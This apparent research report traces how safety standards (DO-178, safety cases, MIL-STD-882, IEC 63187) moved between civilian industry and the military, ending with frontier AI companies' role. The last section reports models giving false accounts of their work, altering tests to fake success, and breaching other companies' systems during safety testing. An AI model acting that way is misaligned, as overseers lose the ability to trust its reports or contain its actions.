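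When Rushby wrote, investigators had not blamed software for any crash of an aircraft in passenger service. That record ended with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. The software met its requirements, which were themselves dangerous. DO-178 mostly covers checking code against requirements, and Rushby had already observed that most errors in aircraft software come from the requirements.

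He also doubted that the document deserved all the credit for the good record. Few companies make aircraft systems, most of them have long experience, and investigators study every accident. The FAA also relies on engineers, approved by the agency but employed by the manufacturers, who follow a project and review it at set stages. A military programme can easily adopt the text of DO-178, but it would have to build or borrow the experience, accident investigation and engineering review.

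### Why military aircraft programmes adopted it

Military aviation adopted civilian software standards partly to keep its access to civil airspace. Around 2000, aviation authorities in most countries began to phase in new requirements for communication, navigation and surveillance equipment. Military aircraft that did not comply faced restrictions on international flights, so in 2001 the US Air Force made compliance compulsory. The FAA recommended DO-178B for showing that flight software was sound. But the software on older military aircraft had followed military standards such as MIL-STD-498, which generally had less structured processes for software safety. Engineers now had to justify old code against DO-178B objectives that it had not been written to meet.

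This is unusually good evidence of civilian influence, because civil authorities controlled something the Air Force needed. But their power did not extend to every military aircraft. Guidance from the European regulator EASA, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, covers software on type-certified aircraft, engines and propellers. Developers who never seek civil approval for a combat aircraft have to follow DO-178 only if a military authority or a contract requires it.

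Shared suppliers were another reason for the military to adopt DO-178C. LDRA's *The adoption of DO-178C in military applications* (2025) says that companies assembling military aircraft often rely on suppliers that also know the civil market. LDRA sells software testing tools and would gain from wider use of the standard, but its explanation is plausible because a supplier that already produces DO-178 evidence for airliners has little reason to maintain a second process for the military.

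*Managing Certification for Software and AEH on Military Programs* (Lenahan, 2014) describes how engineers on the Chinook military helicopter tracked compliance with DO-178B and its counterpart for electronic hardware, DO-254, across several international programmes. By 2014, airworthiness certification requirements had increased demand for both standards, but Lenahan called such rigorous control of development a recent addition to the military industry's technical culture.

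DO-178 does not cover everything a military aircraft does. Its levels depend on harm to the aircraft and the people in it, so software that guides a bomb to the wrong building could, on those definitions alone, belong at Level E. The levels also do not account for mission success. If a fighter's radar stops detecting enemy aircraft but the fighter can still fly home, a civil assessment might call the failure minor, even though it could kill the crew in combat. Airliners do not carry weapons or fight, so civil aviation had no reason to write objectives for either, and armed forces need their own rules for these hazards.

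### Safety cases from reactors to warships

DO-178 specifies what developers must achieve and what evidence they must produce. With a safety case, the developer or operator must also make the argument that the system is safe. Rushby thinks a good safety case can fit an unusual system better than a general standard, but it may depend on the judgement of one team, while a standard contains the experience of a whole industry.

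Civilian industry used safety cases first. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces them in Britain to the nuclear industry. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which it revised in 1965, and operators had to produce a safety case as part of licensing. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 brought a wider change by replacing detailed rules for each industry with general goals. It did not require safety cases, but they became a common way for companies to show that they had met the goals.

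The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. According to Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Cullen thought operators should write safety cases mainly to satisfy themselves that their activities were safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

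Railways got similar regulations in 1994. Defence came next, in 1996, when the Ministry of Defence issued a second version of Defence Standard 00-56, its standard for safety management. This version made safety cases an essential part of buying military systems; the first had not included them. Sujan and colleagues date the ministry's internal rules that followed to 1996 for ships, 2002 for land systems and 2003 for aircraft.

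The ministry also used a civilian risk threshold. British safety law expects operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a coal miner. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Some risks are too high to accept, whatever it costs to reduce them, and others are so low that the operator need not reduce them further. For risks in between, the operator has to justify every measure it leaves out.

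The Ministry of Defence's own documents support the claim that it copied civilian industry, which the dates alone do not prove. Its *An Introduction to System Safety Management in the MOD* (2018) says that the ministry is learning lessons from other sectors. A manual from its aviation regulator is more specific and traces the approach to the 1974 Act, the nuclear licensing laws and Cullen's report. Safety cases later returned to civilian use through defence. When England's health service began to require them for its computer systems, it took the principles from Defence Standard 00-56. Some AI companies have since taken up the idea too.

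Whether safety cases work is less clear. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because making the reasoning explicit seemed sensible, not because anyone had shown that they reduced accidents. Civil aircraft certification has an excellent safety record and does not require them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases in a paper, but Wilkinson replied in a review that she had not shown that they fail and had given too much space to one notorious military example, the Nimrod.

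### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had just refuelled in flight, and leaking fuel had reached a pipe that could be as hot as 400 degrees. The crew could not get to the fire, and the compartment where it burned had no automatic system to put it out.

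The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to official findings quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His terms of reference included considering how to compile safety cases in light of best civilian and military practice, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

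In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a proper one would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He criticised BAE Systems, which had produced the safety case, and others.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later explained what had gone wrong in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The ministry had outsourced the whole safety case to the manufacturer. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 per cent of the hazards were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230. Fuel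 pipes ran close to very hot pipes, which was an obvious hazard, but the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression there.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked the process rather than the quality of the argument. He also distrusted the large diagrams that engineers use to set out a safety argument. The top box normally contains the claim that the system is safe, so it is easy to look only for evidence that supports it.

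Haddon-Cave pointed out that Cullen had heard many of the same complaints when he investigated the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Railway companies had also relied on outside consultants and had written safety cases mainly to comply with regulations, and their auditors had followed paper trails. Civilian safety cases already had these weaknesses, so the Ministry of Defence probably borrowed them along with the method rather than introducing them.

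Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He recommended that the armed services or their regulator write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In his speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (2013), published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, he acknowledged a "huge debt" to Cullen's work. Civil regulators learned from Nimrod in turn. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees the industry where British safety cases began, includes an appendix on the Nimrod failings in its guide for inspectors.

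### What the Military Aviation Authority took from civil regulation

After the review, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010 to regulate military flying. The MAA's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* takes its central principle from Cullen: the operator understands the system best and so must identify the risks and argue that they are under control. The MAA also wants the safety case to last as long as the aircraft, and to cover training and procedures as well as equipment. It did not adopt the name "risk case".

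The MAA deliberately departed from airline practice. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part of the work. The MAA thinks this suits airlines because they all fly in a stable and well-understood setting. Military aircraft do very different jobs, many of them inherently dangerous, so somebody has to consider design, maintenance and use together. In this respect, the MAA's model is closer to the one used for oil platforms.

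The new rules did not solve the problem quickly. The MAA's audits found that safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting it. The MAA commissioned outside research, which reported in 2016, and then revised its approach. Britain's armed forces took the method and the risk threshold from civilian industry but kept supervision and enforcement within the military. The MAA's authority comes from the defence secretary, and its rules apply to civilian contractors who fly aircraft on the military register.

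### Military software and the people who use it

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, offers some evidence that civilian industry has better ways of developing safe software. He argues that military software contributes to accidents because its developers hear from users too late. Under the traditional "waterfall" approach, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. By the time soldiers or sailors try it, major changes are too expensive. Ding says commercial companies have more experience with the alternative, which is to build software in short cycles and let users try each version.

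Ding compared his theory with two established ones. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. The theory of high reliability organisations holds that a well-trained organisation with a strong safety culture can prevent them. Ding traced the events in four cases, using official documents, interviews and the archive of an online forum on computer risks. He looked for evidence that only his theory predicted, such as a known defect that better training could not have fixed. He also looked for signs that the way the software was developed had caused the complexity or operator confusion that the other theories emphasise.

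In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in combat on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that after RCA sent the Navy its requirements document, the two sides met once for a few hours. The Pentagon's 153-page investigation report did not mention RCA.

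In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the Patriot air defence system's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people, and an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. The system had already struggled to tell friend from foe in training. Ding concedes that the F/A-18 case fits normal accidents theory better, because radars working close together had produced false missile tracks that would have been hard to foresee.

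In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew was confused about which station controlled the steering and engines. Sailors had been disabling the touch screen on the ship's navigation system to avoid accidental rudder changes, and the Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists when it modernised the system. The crew was also exhausted and poorly trained on the equipment, which theorists of high reliability organisations would emphasise.

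The fourth case was a success. More than 120,000 people left Kabul by air during the 2021 evacuation. The US Air Force planned flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which worked in short cycles with users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours with users' help.

The cases support Ding's claim that developers need to hear from users early, but they cannot show how much difference early feedback makes. He chose three accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate rival theories, which made the test harder for his own. But he did not include a waterfall system that worked safely for decades or software built in short cycles that failed, so the study cannot compare accident rates. All four cases are American because he had better access to people and records in the United States. The Kabul case was a single 17-day mission,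 in which a planning error could have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker but could not have fired a missile. Ding warns that continuous updates without firm requirements may not suit nuclear command and control.

The study only partly supports the view that civilian industry was the source. Kessel Run belonged to the Air Force, and Ding cautions that lessons from civilian fields where safety comes first, such as air traffic control, may not apply to combat. The Pentagon also already had suitable design standards of its own, but the *McCain*'s touch-screen controls did not follow them.

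## The view that each sector rebuilds what it borrows: the case of MIL-STD-882

A third view is that each sector normally rewrites the practices it borrows from the other to fit its own contracts, laws and chain of command. Britain's armed forces did this when they adopted the safety case and changed it to suit military flying. The view is mostly about written standards, and MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, is a good test of it. Since 1993 the Pentagon has rewritten the standard to suit a more commercial way of buying, reversed part of that change, and spent years considering whether a civilian standard could replace it.

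### Why civilian technology is hard to borrow

The theory behind this view comes from research on weapons. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examined the common claim that civilian innovation makes such weapons much easier to develop. People use the claim to argue both that a ban is urgent and that it would be impractical. Verbruggen drew on theories of technology transfer and concluded that armed forces find civilian technology harder to obtain and use than either side assumes.

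Some of the obstacles are commercial. Defence and civilian companies do business differently, and many technology companies would earn too little from military sales to justify learning the procurement rules. Other obstacles are social. Few people in one industry know people in the other, the two industries innovate differently, and many civilian engineers do not want to work for the military. Google's managers were willing to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, but many employees objected.

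A military buyer that gets past these obstacles still has to modify the technology to meet military standards and develop uses that have no civilian equivalent. Verbruggen also found that the obstacles vary by country. In Israel, about 90 per cent of technology workers are veterans, so they already understand what the armed forces need.

Verbruggen's argument is about technology, and only part of it applies to safety practices. Anyone can buy a published standard, so unwilling engineers cannot keep it from the military. Safety engineers from the two sectors also sit on the same committees, which gives them the social ties that she found lacking elsewhere. The need to adapt still applies, because a standard written for one kind of customer may leave out what another needs. If the Pentagon rejected a civilian safety standard that its own people had worked on, poor contacts and reluctant engineers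 could not explain the decision.

### Removing the tasks and putting them back

Version C of MIL-STD-882, which the Department of Defense issued in January 1993, consisted largely of detailed instructions for 21 tasks. Some concerned management, such as writing a safety plan or tracking hazards. Others were analyses, which could begin with a preliminary list of hazards and go on to individual subsystems, the whole system, and its operation and support. The buyer chose the tasks that suited the project and cited each by number in the contract.

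Version D came out in February 2000, after Perry had told buyers in his memo to avoid military standards. The Department of Defense wrote in the foreword that the revision applied "the tenets of acquisition reform" to system safety. A team from government and industry oversaw the work. Industry's representatives came from G-48, the system safety committee of the trade association GEIA.

The team moved the tasks out of the standard and into a separate reference collection. Eight requirements, which took up about two pages, remained compulsory. Contractors had to document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risks, find ways to reduce them, reduce them to an acceptable level, verify the result, get an official to accept the remaining risk, and track hazards for the life of the system. Version D also kept an order of preference for dealing with a hazard. Engineers were to try first to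 design it out, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training only when the other measures were impractical.

Smith and Forbes (2009), in *Overview of Draft MIL-STD-882D w/CHANGE 1*, explained that the reformers would keep MIL-STD-882 if it set out what contractors had to achieve and stopped prescribing how. Programme offices could then put it in a contract without special approval.

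Smith and Forbes said that version D did not work well. Government and industry knew that engineers would need guidance to replace the missing tasks, but neither provided it. Many people did not realise they could now use the standard without approval, and no Pentagon policy required them to use it. Smith and Forbes concluded that both system safety and the standard had "atrophied". They gave no accident figures to support this claim. They also had a reason to emphasise version D's failings, because they were presenting a draft that would restore the tasks.

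However, the Pentagon's decisions support them. In September 2004 it ordered programmes to use version D. In April 2005 it introduced a training course with the first formal guidance on how to do so, which Smith and Forbes thought should have been ready in 2000. From March 2007 an official had to formally accept a known risk before anyone was exposed to it.

In 2009 industry published its own standard, GEIA-STD-0010, which contained guidance on the tasks. The current edition is SAE's *Standard Best Practices for System Safety Program Development and Execution*, and the G-48 committee is still responsible for it. The tasks are in an appendix, and the latest revision added descriptions of the reports they should produce, similar to the descriptions the military uses.

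Parts of the industry standard closely follow version D. In version D, mishap risk "must be identified, evaluated, and mitigated" to a level acceptable to the appropriate authority. SAE's edition has almost the same sentence, but it uses "should" instead of "must" and sets the acceptable risk at "as low as reasonably practicable", the phrase used in British safety law. A sentence about life-cycle costs differs only in the same change from "must" to "should". G-48 had evidently rebuilt a military text for civilian use, with a different risk threshold and less compulsory wording.

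The Pentagon was meanwhile working on version E, which it began in 2003, according to Walker (2012) in *MIL-STD-882E*, and published in May 2012. In January 2011 the office in charge of systems engineering asked for a general method that fire protection and environmental engineers could also use, which led to an extensive rewrite. Representatives of the armed services went through the text paragraph by paragraph and had to agree unanimously on every change. The last round of consultation brought in 522 comments.

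The result was the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which contains 25 tasks. According to its foreword, government and industry had both asked for the tasks to return. Some contractors evidently wanted the detailed instructions that acquisition reform was meant to spare them. The tasks are optional, and if a contract names none of them, only the definitions and general requirements apply. Version E therefore combines the short compulsory core of version D with an updated version of the list of optional tasks from version C.

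Version E also has firmer rules about risk. Engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a matrix converts the pair into a High, Serious, Medium or Low risk. A hazard that could kill someone is a High risk if it is likely to do so at some point in an item's life, and still a Medium risk if the probability is less than about one in a million. Engineers can call a hazard "eliminated" only if they remove it entirely, not if they rely on training or protective equipment.

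The matrix does not set a maximum risk. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. A representative of the people who will use the system must also agree before the official accepts a High or Serious risk. British safety law does set an upper limit. Two organisations could use the same hazard analysis and still disagree about whether to operate the system.

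### How version E treats software

Software does not fit this matrix well because engineers cannot easily estimate how likely it is to fail. Programs are usually written for one application, so past failure rates are a poor guide. Version E replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. Engineers combine this with the severity of the possible accident to get a software criticality index, which determines how much checking they must do:

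| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no assured opportunity for a person or another system to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
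| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Provides information for decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

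At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further.

Suppose the Army is buying a driverless truck to carry supplies around a base, and its software decides when to brake for pedestrians. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation at the same conference as Walker's, divides the process into four steps:

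1. Engineers identify the hazard, which is that the truck fails to brake and hits someone. This could cause a death, so the severity is catastrophic.
2. They assess how much control the software has. Nothing else can stop the truck in time, so the software is autonomous.
3. They look up the combination in the matrix, which gives index 1. The programme must do the full set of analyses and the in-depth tests.
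4. They check whether the programme has done this work. If it has, they use the results to reassess the risk of a collision. If it has not, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager then has to decide whether to pay for the missing work or ask an official to accept a High risk.

If the designers added a separate sensor that could stop the truck when the main software failed, the software could become semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1 because the accident could still kill someone. To reach index 2, they would need several independent safeguards and a person or second system to complete each command. Reducing the severity could change the index more. If the vehicle were so small and slow that the worst likely injury would lead to one lost day of work, even fully autonomous software would be at index 3.

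A low index does not prove that the risk is low, because the matrix only determines how much work is needed to assess the software. That work depends on analysts being able to learn a lot from the design and code. They can learn less this way about a neural network, because most of its behaviour comes from numerical values set during training.

DO-178, civil aviation's software guideline, also requires more checking where a failure would be more severe. But Smith traces the software section of version E to a 2010 Pentagon handbook and a 2008 NATO guide, and the appendix to version C already included an example software criticality matrix in 1993. The similarity to DO-178 is therefore weak evidence of borrowing. Military and civilian engineers both had software whose failure rate they could not measure, and could have decided independently to control the amount of checking instead.

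### The search for a civilian replacement

U.S. federal agencies have a legal duty to use non-government standards when this is lawful and practical. Under Pentagon rules, officials are to consider an existing non-government standard first, or to help revise or develop one. MIL-STD-882 therefore needs a justification that an industry standard would not.

In February 2021 the Pentagon's standardisation officials decided to set up a working group to review it. The group could recommend adopting a non-government standard, cancelling MIL-STD-882E or revising it. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes how the members identified 31 non-government standards that might do the job. They also agreed on ten essential elements, all of which a replacement had to have. Only one of the 31, the revised GEIA-STD-0010, looked viable enough for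 a full evaluation, which took place between October and December 2022:

| Essential element | What the evaluators found in GEIA-STD-0010 |
|---|---|
| Covers hazard analysis of hardware, software and people | Not enough guidance |
| Applies to any type of military system | No shortcoming listed |
| Has a compatible risk matrix and requires formal risk acceptance | No compulsory matrix, and examples that differ from version E's; too little on who accepts risk, and no requirement to get approval before exposing people to it |
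| Sets out how to track hazards | Not enough detail |
| Explains the process in steps | Similar to version E |
| Gives an order of preference for dealing with hazards | No shortcoming listed |
| Makes safety part of the development process | No shortcoming listed |
| Lets the Pentagon take part in updates and add its own guidance | Pentagon representatives take part, but it is unclear whether they could add guidance |
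| Comes with an existing licence | No licence, so users would have to buy copies |
| Has wording that can bind a contractor | Not contractually binding |

The evaluators concluded that GEIA-STD-0010 could not replace MIL-STD-882E, and the working group's voting members agreed in December 2022.

Some of the objections are about engineering, such as the lack of guidance on analysing software. Others are about the Pentagon's ability to make people follow the standard. If a contract cites a document that tells the contractor what it "should" do, the buyer has little to enforce. Risk acceptance also works only if the standard makes clear that nobody may be exposed to a hazard until an official has accepted the risk. G-48 had softened these parts, among others, when it adapted the military text for general use.

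The criteria also favoured the existing standard. A rival needed a risk matrix compatible with the Pentagon's and a licence that the Pentagon had not yet negotiated. An industry committee writing for many customers would have no particular reason to meet either condition. The Pentagon could have arranged a licence itself or put its own risk matrix in an annex. It later considered asking standards bodies about an annex.

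Verbruggen's conclusion therefore holds here, though several of her reasons do not. G-48 had helped produce version D, and Pentagon representatives were involved in the industry standard, so the two sides had close ties and a shared technical language. The main obstacle was that a military buyer wanted compulsory wording and control over who could accept risk. The case is also poor evidence that defence rejects civilian ideas, because the only civilian candidate that came close was largely a reworked military standard.

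In March 2023, after the rejection, the Defense Standardization Council, which oversees the Pentagon's standards, told the working group to do more to show that it had met its legal duty. The group had to ask standards bodies whether they were willing and able to meet the Pentagon's needs. It also had to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E, to improve the standard and to guide any work on a civilian one. Hales reported that the members expected the gap analysis to take two or three months from the end of May 2023.

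It took much longer. By October 2024 the technical team had identified 62 gaps, and six meetings to review them were scheduled for August to October. DeLuca and Vega (2024) also reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the request to standards bodies was still a draft. It would ask whether they could develop a new standard, revise an existing one, add a Pentagon annex, or combine several documents. If the council decided to keep the military standard, the Air Force would prepare version F and then decide what to put in version G.

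### The civilian harm change and the position in 2026

While the review continued, the Pentagon made a change that had no equivalent in civilian industry. In August 2022 the defence secretary approved a plan to reduce the harm that military operations cause to civilians. The plan included updating MIL-STD-882E so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features that could help reduce this harm, such as ways to make a weapon safe, abort an attack after launch, or adjust the size of an explosion.

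The Air Force completed a draft in June 2023, and the Pentagon issued the change on 27 September, just before the end-of-fiscal-year deadline. A separate presentation, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), sets out the new text. It defines civilian harm as including deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property from military operations and, as far as practicable, effects on essential services and other systems that civilians depend on.

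This considerably extended the standard's subject. Version E had defined a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. But a weapon can work as intended and still kill civilians near its target, and the attacker may have expected them to be there. Writers of standards for cars or airliners do not have to deal with this problem.

The new text may have only a modest practical effect. It lists civilian harm requirements as one example of the requirements that a programme must identify, put in the system's specification and pass on to subcontractors. It does not require any particular weapon to have an abort function. Its effect on a design therefore depends on what other Pentagon policies require.

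The Pentagon's review has not yet produced a publicly listed version F. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, shows no change to the standard after September 2023 and lists the edition from that month, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as active and current. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to MIL-STD-882E in safety rules it issued for one of its test centres on 1 May 2026.

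Military projects can still use civilian standards under MIL-STD-882. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car industry's functional safety standard in this way. MIL-STD-882E provides a general method for classifying risks but gives little guidance on which measures suit each level of risk, and the car standard could fill this gap. The Pentagon also planned to adopt SAE 1025, a civilian standard for failure modes and effects analysis, in July 2026. Its engineers had continued to use the cancelled military procedure, MIL-STD-1629A. The Pentagon can adopt a civilian standard for a single method more easily because it can keep its own rules on who accepts the risk.

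### IEC 63187, a defence standard from a civilian body

Another possibility is to write a defence standard within a civilian organisation from the start. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology, has been trying this since 2018 with IEC 63187. Inge and Potiron (2024), who both work on the draft, explain the project in *System Safety for Complex and Defence Systems*. Inge is at Defence Equipment & Support, which buys equipment for Britain's armed forces, and Potiron is at the arms manufacturer KNDS France. Experts from ten countries have taken part, including some who do not work only in defence.

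The working group originally planned to borrow directly by producing a defence version of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that many civilian industries use. During drafting, the members decided that another specialised version would not solve the problems they saw and would be no easier for companies to apply. Existing safety standards concentrated on the failure of individual parts, but modern defence systems could become dangerous through interactions between parts that were all working. The standards were also difficult to use across several layers of suppliers.

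The group instead based the new standard on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a general systems engineering standard that covers how to organise a complex project from the first idea to disposal. IEC 63187 adds safety requirements to the processes in that standard. At each level of a system, engineers set safety objectives and meet them through the design or by passing requirements down to the next level. For example, a missile's manufacturer might give its supplier of guidance computers a requirement, which becomes an objective for the supplier's engineers.

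The draft leaves more to negotiation than MIL-STD-882E does. Each harm, hazard, objective and requirement gets a "measure of importance", which expresses how much the customer cares about it. This measure has a similar role to the software criticality index, but the draft does not fix the levels or their consequences. Instead, the customer and supplier agree on a scheme that suits the system. This should help with unusual systems and with risks that change during use, but it could make two projects' results hard to compare. Inge and Potiron acknowledge that the standard's adoption will depend heavily on showing that workable schemes are possible.

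The draft for voting, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), also allows for other standards. It includes ways to accept older equipment and parts built to recognised industry standards. It does not cover particular methods, such as fault trees, or hazards from a component's materials if a more specific standard covers them, which would presumably include the explosive in many warheads. A military buyer would still need other documents for these methods and hazards.

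IEC representatives briefed the Pentagon's working group on the draft in April 2023. The draft would meet some of the ten essential elements better than GEIA-STD-0010 did, because the drafters wrote it for use in contracts and its numbered requirements are meant to be binding. The risk matrix could still be a problem, because the draft leaves each customer and supplier to negotiate a scheme rather than requiring a single matrix. The Pentagon could, however, insist on its own matrix whenever it was the customer.

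The Pentagon does not resist civilian standards on every subject. *Systems and software engineering* (2026), which ISO published with other standards bodies in February, sets requirements for systems engineering on defence projects and lists the Pentagon among its intended users. It is based on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. Civilian bodies can therefore produce standards specifically for defence buyers, at least where the standard does not have to specify who may accept a risk to life.

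IEC 63187 is well behind schedule. The first formal draft, in September 2022, attracted 178 comments from national committees, and a second went out in June 2024. Voting on the main part opened in September 2025 and closed on 28 November. Inge and Potiron had hoped for publication in early 2026, but the European edition of the main part is now planned for April 2027. In August 2026 the German standards body, DIN, issued the text as a draft, *Systems engineering* (2026). Its summary still describes the standard as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a plan the drafters had abandoned.

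## The view that frontier AI has reversed the flow: AI companies as the source of military safety practice

MIL-STD-882E requires analysis of design and code for the most dangerous software, but such analysis reveals little about a frontier AI model. Evidence about the model's safety has to come from tests and from knowledge of how it was trained, and a few companies have most of both.

People who think frontier AI has reversed the direction of transfer base their view on this dependence. The companies build the models, know best how they fail, and write the tests and safeguards, so an army that buys a model also gets their safety practices. The claim covers the technology and the methods for testing and restraining it, but covers enforcement only where a company keeps running the safeguards after the sale.

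### Why the Pentagon depends on the companies

Armed forces have tested software for decades, partly because of their own accidents. *Off Target* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cites the 1991 failure of a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a timing error let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The report describes military testing as reasonably effective for conventional software, because engineers can trace the rules a program follows. Much of that experience does not carry over to neural networks.

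The Pentagon has acknowledged the companies' lead. When its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, it described its approach to AI as "commercial-first" and credited frontier companies with pioneering work on the technology's risks as well as its benefits. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that AI companies had a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026). Both statements were convenient for the people who made them, since officials who leave safeguards to a supplier have less to answer for if the safeguards fail. The statements are still good evidence that the Pentagon expected AI companies to bring safety practices with them.

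The companies can also withhold a model's weights, the numbers set in training, which an outside tester would most like to have. Anyone who holds the weights can examine and alter the model directly. Soon after the 2025 awards, an Anthropic official said that the company did not share its weights, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said in the same article that the government could do far more with the weights than with access to the model alone.

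### What arrives with a model

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A company might commit to restricting access to any model that can break into well-defended computers. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns, which is the kind of decision a framework is meant to guide. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) links the White House's new interest in controlling powerful models to the arrival of models that could find security flaws very quickly. So far, though, frameworks have influenced military practice indirectly, since a military buyer gets a model that has been through the company's framework but doesn't have to adopt the framework's thresholds for its own decisions.

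Companies use capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached such a threshold. These evaluations test what the model can do, including things the companies hope it cannot do, and they can be dangerous. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that in August 2026 Meta became the third major AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. An armed force that copied the evaluations would also need better ways to contain them.

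AI companies report a model's test results and known faults in a system card, which people without access to the model can read. In March 2026 CNAS used the cards for two 2025 models to warn national security officials about deception. OpenAI's GPT-5 had sometimes produced invented citations and false claims about what it had done, while its written reasoning contradicted its answer to the user. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had occasionally altered tests so that a failed coding task looked successful. The developers found and published these faults themselves, which supports the view that the flow has reversed, but they also decide what goes into the cards.

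Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and these refusals are harder to carry over unchanged to military use than anything else that comes with a model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That refusal is a sensible safeguard for the public, but choosing targets is part of an air force's work.

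OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes how the company monitors the use of its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud and runs the safety checks around them itself. These checks include classifiers, which are separate programs that sort requests or answers by whether they appear to break a rule. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. The company says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits on use. This kind of monitoring ends when OpenAI stops providing it, unlike fault tree analysis, which contractors could continue without Bell Laboratories once they had learned it.

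While OpenAI brought the monitoring, the same contract contains a safety practice that came from defence. It requires rigorous verification, validation and testing in realistic conditions for any use of the models in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The clause cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which already required the military to test weapons before using them.

### The July 2025 agreements

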